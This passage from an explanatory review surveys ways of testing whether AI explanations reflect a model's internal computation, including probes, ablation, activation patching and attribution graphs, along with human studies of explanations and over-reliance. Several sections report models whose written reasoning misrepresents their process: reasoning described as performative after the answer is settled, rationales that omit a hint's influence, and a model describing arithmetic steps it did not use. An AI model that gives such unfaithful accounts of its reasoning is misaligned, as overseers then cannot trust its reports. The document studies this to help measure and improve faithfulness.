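| Rewording | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on inserted mistakes nearly doubled the score for mistakes, but it left the score for cutting almost unchanged and worsened the score for rewording. Across all the models and both datasets, the rewording score fell in 8 of 12 cases after this training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistake and rewording scores may conflict, because the first rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning and the second rewards it for ignoring them. A developer who reported only the mistake score could claim a large improvement in faithfulness that the other tests don't support.

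Combining the parameters of two trained models raised some scores much further. Merging the models trained on cutting and filler produced scores of 0.376 for cutting and 0.380 for filler, but the rewording score worsened to −0.040.

Training on the unlearning score carried over to the other measures more reliably, improving the scores for the four edits and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on an edit-based measure improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, but by widely varying amounts. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning score as the better training target. Their recommendation depends on the score reflecting the knowledge in each step, which the result with shuffled text puts in doubt. They claim only to have tested how far their measures agree, not that any of them is valid.

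## Comparing explanations with the model's internal computation

Researchers who can read a model's internal vectors can look for more direct evidence of faithfulness than they would get by comparing its outputs. Suppose a rationale rejects Jones because she wrote the novel and Miyazaki wrote the film. If the rationale is faithful, the model should represent that difference, and its answer should depend on it. A probe can test whether the model represents the difference, but researchers have to change the model's internal states to test whether the answer depends on it.

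### How to train and read a probe

A probe for the Miyazaki example would take four steps:

1. Collect passages about films adapted from books, and label each writer's name as the film's writer or the novelist.
2. Run the model on each passage and record the vector at each name in one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector.
4. Measure its accuracy on passages it has not seen, then repeat the process for the other layers.

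A linear probe computes p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where h is the model's vector, w and b are learned while the model stays unchanged, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), success with such a simple classifier is evidence that the vector encodes the information in an easily accessible form.

A probe's accuracy must be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the names belong to novelists, a probe that always predicts "novelist" is right 70% of the time. The test passages must also be separate from the training passages, because vectors from the same text resemble one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the vectors from one chain of thought in the same set for this reason.

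The same probing method also works on written reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses it to detect whether a step in a school mathematics problem adds, subtracts or multiplies. But a high score may not reflect how the model answers, because the probe may have learned the task itself, or the model may encode the information without using it.

### Checking whether the probe did the work

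Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the possibility that the probe learns the task itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

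| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

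*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may not resemble natural language tasks, because a lookup table could solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control tasks' random tags dropped substantially when the probes used vectors from a model with random parameters. The control score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

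In the film example, a probe might learn to label Diana Wynne Jones as a novelist from her name alone. Swapping the names in the test passages would reveal this, because the correct labels would change.

### Removing the information

Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed information from BERT's last layer and measured whether its word predictions changed. If w is a direction of length 1 that a linear probe uses, then

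h′ = h − (h · w)w

is the same vector with nothing left along that direction. The researchers trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common label.

Removing anything from a vector can damage a model, so they used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the removed labels back and retrained the prediction layer to see whether accuracy recovered. The table gives their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its initial accuracy was about 94%.

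| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy when the word was visible, and reduced it by less than one percentage point when the word was hidden. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the edited layer.

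The method can remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The paper then tested mean projection, which finds one direction per label by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for the others. Removing detailed part-of-speech information this way lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use this information, though less than the original experiment suggested. Another method, LEACE, gave similar results.

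These methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so a model could keep the same information in a more complicated form. The experiments measured word prediction, and a question-answering model may rely on different information.

### Ablating and patching components

Researchers can also ablate attention heads, which doesn't require deciding in advance what information to look for. To ablate a head, they set its output to zero or replace it with the head's average output over many inputs, then measure the change in the model's answer. Using the average is less likely to produce vectors that did not occur in training. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads gives a baseline.

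Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, show why a random baseline matters. They removed the most relevant sentence from a model's documents and identified the attention heads whose outputs changed most. Ablating the top ten shifted the model's word probabilities by an average score of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The selected heads had a larger average effect, but the random score had a spread of 0.76, so some random groups probably had about as much effect.

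If ablating an attention head has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the head is unimportant. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others stop working. Ablating a head can therefore understate its importance, just as deleting a sentence can when another sentence contains the same evidence.

Activation patching replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. The two inputs should differ only in what the researcher wants to study. For instance, one question might ask who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle* and the other who wrote the novel. Let p be the probability of "Miyazaki". The share of the difference that a patch restores is

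(p after patching − p for novel) / (p for film − p for novel).

Suppose p is 0.90 for the film question and 0.10 for the novel question, and that copying the vector at the word "film" into the novel run, at the word "novel", raises p to 0.70. This patch restores (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 75%, of the difference. A researcher should also copy in vectors from unrelated positions and add random noise of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have this effect.

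*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies patching to written reasoning by copying vectors from a chain of thought into a run where the model answers directly. On average, 17% of these vectors led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer, and 28% did so for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some points in the reasoning therefore carry enough information to solve the problem in a form the model can use when answering directly, but most don't.

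### Early work on BERT's layers

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, were among the first to probe a question-answering transformer layer by layer. They trained BERT on HotpotQA, bAbI and SQuAD, whose questions mostly require matching a question to a differently worded sentence. Their probes looked for types of entity, relations between entities, mentions of the same entity, the type of question, and whether a sentence contained a supporting fact. They also plotted the vectors for individual words to see which ones moved closer together.

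One bAbI example used by van Aken and colleagues asks what Emily is afraid of. The passage states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats, along with several irrelevant statements about mice and sheep. They concluded that BERT goes through similar phases on all three datasets. It first groups related words, then connects entities with their attributes, matches the question to supporting facts, and finally separates the answer from the rest of the text. They could recognise some wrong answers from the vectors in early layers. Training BERT to answer questions barely changed how well the probes found entities and relations, so BERT had apparently learned these beforehand.

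These phases resemble the steps of a structured explanation, but the evidence doesn't show that BERT's answers depend on them. The probes were two-layer neural networks, which Hewitt and Liang found could easily memorise labels. Van Aken and colleagues also did not remove the probed information to see whether the answers changed.

Another layer-by-layer study, *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020), had different results. It scored words by integrated gradients and found that the interaction between question and passage was strongest in the early layers. On "how much" and "how many" questions, the later layers focused on other numbers in the passage, yet BERT still answered correctly, so highlighting words based on those layers could make a correct answer look like a lucky guess.

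### Right answers without the expected reasoning

Experiments that shorten questions give more reason to doubt that a model needs the steps in an explanation to answer correctly. Shi Feng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model gave the same answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, they reduced SQuAD questions from about eleven words to about two. People answered far fewer of the shortened questions correctly.

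The model may still rely on "Tesla" and "money" when they appear in the full question, and make an overconfident guess when they don't. But an explanation that says the model needed to understand the whole question would be hard to defend.

Sewon Min and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that reads each HotpotQA paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from two of them. It reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop systems of the time. They also found that people could answer over 80% of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs supposedly required. Often only one entity in the available text fits the type of answer requested. A probe that finds both supporting facts in a model's vectors therefore can't show that the model combined them to answer.

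Yixuan Tang and colleagues (2021) divided HotpotQA questions into simpler sub-questions and gave both versions to several multi-hop systems. The systems failed many of the sub-questions even when they had answered the full question correctly. For example, if a system correctly answers what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer, but can't identify the woman, a decomposition that includes identifying her is probably a poor account of how the system found the answer. However, the systems were trained on long questions, so some failures may have come from the unfamiliar shorter form.

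### Following a two-hop question through a language model

A language model can answer some two-hop questions from memory without writing any reasoning. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The expected steps are to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then recall his mother.

The researchers tested each hop separately. For the first, they checked whether describing Wonder rather than someone else made the model's vectors favour his name. For the second, they adjusted the vectors to favour his name slightly more and checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts passed both tests. On average, the evidence was strong for the first hop and only moderate for the second.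 Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Some answers may instead come from a direct association between the first and last entities. In a later study, Yang's group removed questions that seemed open to this shortcut and kept those for which the model knew both facts. The best models answered about 80% of them correctly when the intermediate entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. A two-step explanation may therefore match the same model's computation on one kind of question but not on another.

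Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) studied when a model performs each hop of a two-hop query. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied a vector from the end of "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt, where the model had to describe what the vector represents. The description often named John Lennon. The model typically identified him in its early layers and his spouse in later ones. This order can cause failures, because by the time the model has identified Lennon, it may have passed the layers that hold the facts about his marriage.

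To test this, they copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the model could process them through those layers again. They tried many pairs of layers for each question, and in up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one pair produced the right answer. Because any one success was enough, the figure probably overstates how often late timing was the cause. Still, the model evidently contained information about the second hop that it hadn't used.

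Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traces the route in more detail. The researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs with a substitute whose units, called features, more often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

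This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because changing the step changed the answer in the expected way. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. In related work from the same group, the substitute model's most likely next word matched the original model's about half the time. The Dallas example shows that a model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often models do so.

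### Reading the answer before the reasoning reaches it

It may be possible to read a model's answer from its vectors long before its written reasoning states it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Simple linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers trained attention probes, which learn how to combine the vectors of all the tokens so far, to predict the option a model would eventually choose. For comparison, they had another model read the reasoning up to the same point and identify the option the text had reached, if any.

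The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader became more accurate. A value near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

MMLU-Redux contains many questions that mostly require recall, and the probes could often predict the answer from the start. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the probes' accuracy rose more gradually, along with the text reader's. In one MMLU response, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another response, the probe's prediction changed when the model identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

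Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing without revealing that it is already confident. The word may suggest more than they measured, because a model can favour an answer early and still use the remaining text to check it. They also found about half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and changes of course per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout, so these passages often reflect uncertainty.

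Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, asked for an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence after which this confidence rises most. They studied only responses where reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in the right answer. On average, Gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Attention probes could usually find the boundary from the model's vectors, often with a short delay.

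When the researchers changed half the numbers after the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 72% of cases, compared with 27% when they changed half the numbers before it. The later text mattered much less, but changing it still altered more than a quarter of the answers. This suggests a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that the later text is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer.

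Early-answer probes may also detect the candidate a model is about to mention rather than one it has chosen. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a model's vector must contain information about the word the model is about to write. They trained separate probes to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the candidate it would finally choose. On artificial puzzles, they applied both probes to Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probe for the next mention was 96.6% accurate, against a baseline of 23.4%, while the probe for the final answer was 22.1% accurate, against a baseline of 18.6%.

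They also took the vector from just before one candidate's name and patched it into the position just before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the vector came from a random position. Noise of the same size had almost no effect. The next name often changed, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any patch. A researcher who tested only whether patching changed the next name could have mistaken a signal about wording for a decision about the answer.

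On MMLU, Han and colleagues got the opposite result. With Qwen3-8B, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the next mention, and it did well even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions itself. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often favour an answer early on such questions. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the researchers can't say what reversed the result.

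The meaning of an early signal also depends on what the probe learned to predict. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether a model will be right from finding when its preference becomes stable. Other probes are used to look for the cause of an answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin report using a model's internal states, before it wrote anything, to detect whether a hint would bias its reasoning. This worked at least as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought. Such a probe could help when a rationale omits the hint, if the researcher knows what kind of hint to look for.

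### Three explanations of "Austin"

For the question about Dallas, an attention map might highlight "Dallas", "state" and "capital", which all matter, but it can't highlight "Texas", because the word isn't in the prompt. Ablating the head behind the map could show that the head contributes to the answer, but not that it carries the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

A rationale can state the missing fact: "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The experiment with California supports this account, but the attribution graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the rationale leaves out. The same model explained its arithmetic less accurately. When it added 36 and 59, one route estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's rationale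 may therefore match its computation on one question but not on another.

If the model wrote the rationale about Texas before answering, a probe might find "Austin" when the rationale begins. This would suggest that the written steps didn't produce the answer, but they could still describe steps the model had taken internally. To check whether they do, a tester would need to change the model's internal representation of Texas.

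A structured explanation would have two steps, with "Texas" as the result of the first and an input to the second. It is the easiest of the three to test because each part implies what an intervention should do. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it does. If the answer had stayed "Austin", the structure would have described a valid way to answer the question that the model didn't use. The structure would still be incomplete after passing this test, because it omits the direct route from Dallas to Austin.

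The internal evidence is selective as well. Lindsey and colleagues removed weaker connections from their graphs and grouped related features by hand. Their method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. Finding a feature for Texas doesn't explain how the model's parameters connect Dallas with Texas.

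## Testing explanations on people

People may not be able to use an explanation even if it matches the model's computation. For example, knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin may not help anyone notice when the model names the wrong capital. Researchers use five kinds of measure to test whether explanations help people. The table lists them from the weakest evidence of usefulness to the strongest.

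| Measure | Participants | Control | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with highlights that people mark | Two or more trained annotators per question | A random highlight of the same length | F1, compared with the annotators' agreement with one another |
| Ratings | Several raters per explanation, unaware of its source | An "explanation" that only restates the answer | Average scores, and agreement between raters |
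| Pairwise preference | Readers unaware of the sources, and many questions | Random order and similar length | Share of comparisons won, allowing for repeated votes by one person or on one question |
| Predicting the model's answers | Groups with and without explanations | The same questions without explanations | Gain in accuracy, corrected for rationales that give the answer away |
| Deciding whether to accept an answer | Separate groups, with about 70 to 120 people each in the studies below | The answer with the model's confidence | Accuracy on right and wrong answers separately, allowing for differences between people and between questions |

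Only the last measure puts people in a user's position. Someone who asks a question has to decide whether to believe the model's answer, but seldom needs to predict it. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings and simplified tasks can mislead researchers about how explanations affect real decisions.

### Agreement and ratings

To measure agreement, researchers compare the words a model highlights with the words people marked as supporting the answer. If an annotator marks "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki" and the model highlights "film", "written", "Hayao" and "Miyazaki", three of the four highlighted words match, and they cover three of the six marked words, so F1 is 0.60. This score is evidence of plausibility at most, because nobody has used the explanation for anything. Higher agreement can even accompany lower faithfulness. On MultiRC, the highlights that matched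 people's least scored highest on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness.

Annotators disagree too, which limits the score a system can reach. Three members of Lamm's team analysed the same 100 questions. Their average pairwise F1 for identifying phrases that refer to the same thing was 84.1, counting only questions that both members of a pair considered suitable for QED. The team's baseline system, given the correct answer, scored 64.6 on the development questions, about 20 points below human agreement.

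People often rate a response as helpful even when it explains nothing, so helpfulness ratings are hard to interpret without a control group that gets no real explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, included a control group whose "explanation" only restated a fact-checking system's verdict and its certainty. Participants still rated it 3.32 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.80 and 3.88 for two kinds of real explanation. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, found that half of the participants who received only an answer considered the response helpful.

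Higher ratings also don't guarantee greater usefulness. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) compared rationales from a GPT-2 model trained only to explain with those from one trained both to answer and to explain. On ECQA, three raters, all co-authors of the paper, judged that 28.5% of the first model's rationales gave valid reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the second's. Yet a BERT classifier that learned to answer using these rationales was 46.0% accurate with the first set and 46.8% with the second. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second model's invented statements, though often false, gave the classifier useful hints about other options.

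In that experiment, the rationales were useful to a classifier, but the same inventions might well mislead a person. The raters also agreed poorly about the human-written rationales, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.18 for validity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The study is therefore a reason to be wary of using ratings to choose training data, but it doesn't show how ratings relate to people's decisions.

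### Choosing between two explanations

In a pairwise comparison, each reader only has to choose the better of two explanations, which avoids differences in how raters use a scale. Li and Du used such comparisons to test their semantic graphs against words highlighted by attention scores and against generated reasoning chains. Volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced each explanation, "overwhelmingly" chose the graphs over the attention highlights as more grounded and informative. They also preferred the graphs to the reasoning chains, mainly because they had to check whether the chains were true.

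The study used ten questions and "over four volunteers", and Li and Du report no vote counts. A two-sided sign test would favor the graphs at the usual 5% level only if most volunteers preferred them on at least nine of the ten questions, since eight would give a p-value of 0.11. Recruiting more volunteers would make each question's result more reliable, but it would not show that the preference holds for other questions.

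The question of which explanation was more grounded also favoured the graphs, which the model had extracted from the passage. A reader can prefer a graph without noticing that it omits the fact that supports the answer, as the printed graph for the question about Princess Anne's grandfather does.

### Predicting the model's answers

In a simulatability test, people, or another model standing in for them, predict what a model will answer. The gain from an explanation is their accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The simplest version of this test is flawed for written rationales, which may reveal the answer without showing why the model gave it.

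Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, called leakage-adjusted simulatability. As Kunz and colleagues describe it, the method separates the cases in which the rationale alone is enough to predict the answer. The score is the average of the gains in the two groups, with equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain where the rationale leaks the answer + gain where it does not).

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak the answer. Seeing the rationale raises accuracy from 60% to 95% in those cases and lowers it from 50% to 45% in the other 20. The uncorrected gain is 27 points, almost all of it from leakage. The corrected score is (35 − 5) / 2, or 15 points. The correction reduces the influence of leaking rationales but doesn't remove it, so a tester should also report the gain for each group separately.

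It is better to show people an explanation of the model's answer to one question and have them predict its answer to another. If a model just returns the first personal name in the passage, a rationale about the film and the novel, however convincing, would lead people to predict the wrong answer once the sentences were reordered. Prediction on changed questions is therefore the only one of the five measures that also gives some evidence about faithfulness.

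Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used this idea to train models. In one setting, a model answers a question that contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. Another simulator makes the same prediction after seeing the answer but not the reasoning. The first simulator's accuracy minus the second's measures how much the reasoning helps prediction, and it is negative if the reasoning misleads.

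Plain accuracy would be a poor score here. The hints reserved for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to only 16% of MMLU questions, so a simulator that always predicted no effect would be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead used

G-mean = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as such. The lazy simulator has a recall of zero and scores zero. One that detects 60% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.73.

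Training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. The model also learned from unfaithful reasoning that it had rewritten to mention the hint's influence. The score for hints rose by about 35 points, but for more general changes, such as asking about a different substance or reversing "most" to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints against an option. The model may mostly have learned to report a familiar kind of influence.

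The simulator is a language model, so these results show that the reasoning contains the necessary information but don't show that people would find it. Someone skimming several pages of reasoning could easily miss one sentence about a professor.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested explanations on people, using a model that identifies birds in photographs. They divided 180 participants into nine groups and asked them to predict which images the model would classify correctly. Five kinds of heat map helped no more than having no explanation, but explanations based on concepts or on what would change the model's answer did better. Despite the title, the heat maps came from methods such as gradients and LIME rather than attention weights. The study had about 20 people per group and did not involve question answering, so it is weak evidence about attention maps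 over text.

### The QED rater study

Lamm and colleagues tested the decision users face when they judge whether an answer is correct. They selected 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to real questions from Natural Questions. The incorrect answers were a model's mistakes, and the correct ones came from questions that the same model had left unanswered because its confidence was too low. This made the correct answers harder to recognise than usual.

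The participants were 354 native English speakers in the United States, divided into three groups. All of them saw the question, the passage and the highlighted answer. One group (121 people) saw nothing else, another (117) also saw the answer's sentence highlighted, and the third (116) also saw which phrases in the question and passage supposedly referred to the same thing. Each person judged about 40 answers, after being told that the system was wrong about half the time.

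| Display | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.5% | 90.4% | 44.6% |
| Sentence | 69.7% | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| QED | 70.2% | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The 44.6% follows from the other two figures in its row, since half of the answers were wrong. Even with QED, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Highlighting the sentence produced most of the overall gain, and the matched phrases added another 0.5 points.

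The 14,115 judgments are not independent, because each person made many of them and each question received many. Lamm and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, a regression that lets raters differ in skill and questions in difficulty. If p is the probability of a correct judgment, the model predicts its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For wrong answers, QED raised the log-odds by 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For a typical rater and question, this raises p from about 42% to 49%. The sentence alone raised the log-odds by 0.15, which is less clearly different from zero. Treating the judgments as independent would put the QED gain about 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3.

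The mixed model lets questions differ in difficulty but not in how much an explanation helps. With only 50 wrong answers, a few questions that suited QED could have produced much of the gain, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the model's estimate.

The results for correct answers are less clear. In the mixed model, QED lowered the log-odds relative to no explanation, from 2.94 to 2.69 above the same baseline, or from about 93% to 92% for a typical case. Lamm and colleagues report this drop as statistically significant, but the raw averages barely differ. The two can disagree because the mixed model adjusts for which people judged which questions. Compared with the sentence alone, QED lowered raw accuracy on correct answers by 1.8 points.

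Lamm and colleagues suggest that more complex displays make people less willing to call an answer correct. The groups did so 73.1%, 72.6% and 70.5% of the time. Extra suspicion is more useful when half of the answers are wrong than when most are right. Taken at face value, the raw figures imply that people judge answers more accurately with QED than with the highlighted sentence only if the system is wrong more than about 41% of the time. If the same rates held for a system that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 87.9% of its answers correctly with the sentence and 86.5% with QED, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

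Lamm and colleagues told raters that the system had used the highlighted information, but they had written the explanations by hand. The study therefore tests the form of the explanation and not any model's faithfulness. The test is also favourable, because a hand-written explanation of a wrong answer can show exactly where the reasoning fails. Their baseline system often matched the wrong phrases, and its explanations might have raised doubts about correct answers or made wrong ones look sound.

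### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

The QED study had no group that saw the model's confidence, which is much easier to display than an explanation. González and colleagues added this control and calibrated the confidence scores so that answers given with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time. Their system searched Wikipedia for passages and selected an answer from them. In each of seven groups, 75 crowd workers judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. The groups with explanations also saw the confidence score. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

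| Information given with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | – |
| Confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Evidence paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Handwritten summary of the evidence | 71.3% | – |

When the system spoke, adding the evidence sentence to the confidence score reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 34%. The overall result implies that acceptance of correct answers rose from about 76% to 85%. The paragraph and the summary were not significantly better than confidence alone, perhaps because they were harder to follow by ear. Yet at least 80% of participants called each kind of response helpful if it included confidence or an explanation, so the helpfulness ratings did not reflect most of these differences.

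The gains are much larger than in the QED study partly because Lamm and colleagues gave everyone the passage, while González and colleagues' control groups had no text to check the answer against. Two other design choices probably made the explanations look better. No group saw the confidence score on screen without evidence, so some of the advantage of written evidence over spoken confidence may come from reading instead of listening. The researchers also removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence failed to justify it, and in ordinary use such cases would lead people to reject correct answers.

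Most of the remaining mistakes involved evidence that was merely plausible. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" with 37% confidence and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence doesn't mention adoptive parents, but many people accepted it. Matching words misled others. Asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, 15 in each. A QED analysis might expose this error by showing that the system had equated one league with two. González and colleagues considered such analyses too complex for speech and didn't test them.

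In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found no comparable benefit in studies with 1,626 people. They tested whether people and a model could do better together than either could alone. In earlier studies where explanations had helped, the model was usually far more accurate than the people. At spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were 51.1% accurate, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to defer to such a model will improve their accuracy, but the model alone would still be more accurate.

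Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. They used two sets of product reviews and 20 law-school admission questions that test logic. On the logic questions, the model was 65% accurate and people in a pilot study were 67% accurate. On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and confidence were more accurate than people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the logic questions and one set of reviews, explaining only the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

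This is over-reliance, meaning that people accept advice they should reject. The logic questions tested it severely because a human expert had written the explanations as short arguments. When the model chose a wrong option, participants read a competent argument for it. In another version, the explanation also argued for the second most likely answer when the model was unsure. People were then less likely to follow the model in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of participants who saw this version called the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

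González and colleagues propose that explanations helped in their study because they gave people new information. Quoted evidence can contain a fact that the reader didn't know, while highlighting in a review only marks words already on the screen. An argument for an answer to a logic question also adds no outside evidence, though it may make the answer more persuasive. The proposal fits both sets of results, but the studies differed in too many ways to confirm it.

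### When readers can check the evidence

Warren and colleagues examined explanations from a more recent language model, Qwen2.5-14B. Each of 208 participants assessed eight fact-checking verdicts, half of them wrong, and could use each verdict or choose to do more research. One group read a rationale for the verdict, another read a rationale, produced with CLUE, for the model's uncertainty, and the control group saw only the restated verdict and certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

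| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Rationale for verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Rationale for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the system's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But people with a rationale were less likely to open all the documents. Participants said they based 67.8% of their decisions at least partly on the evidence, more than on any other source of information. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though these correlations were small.

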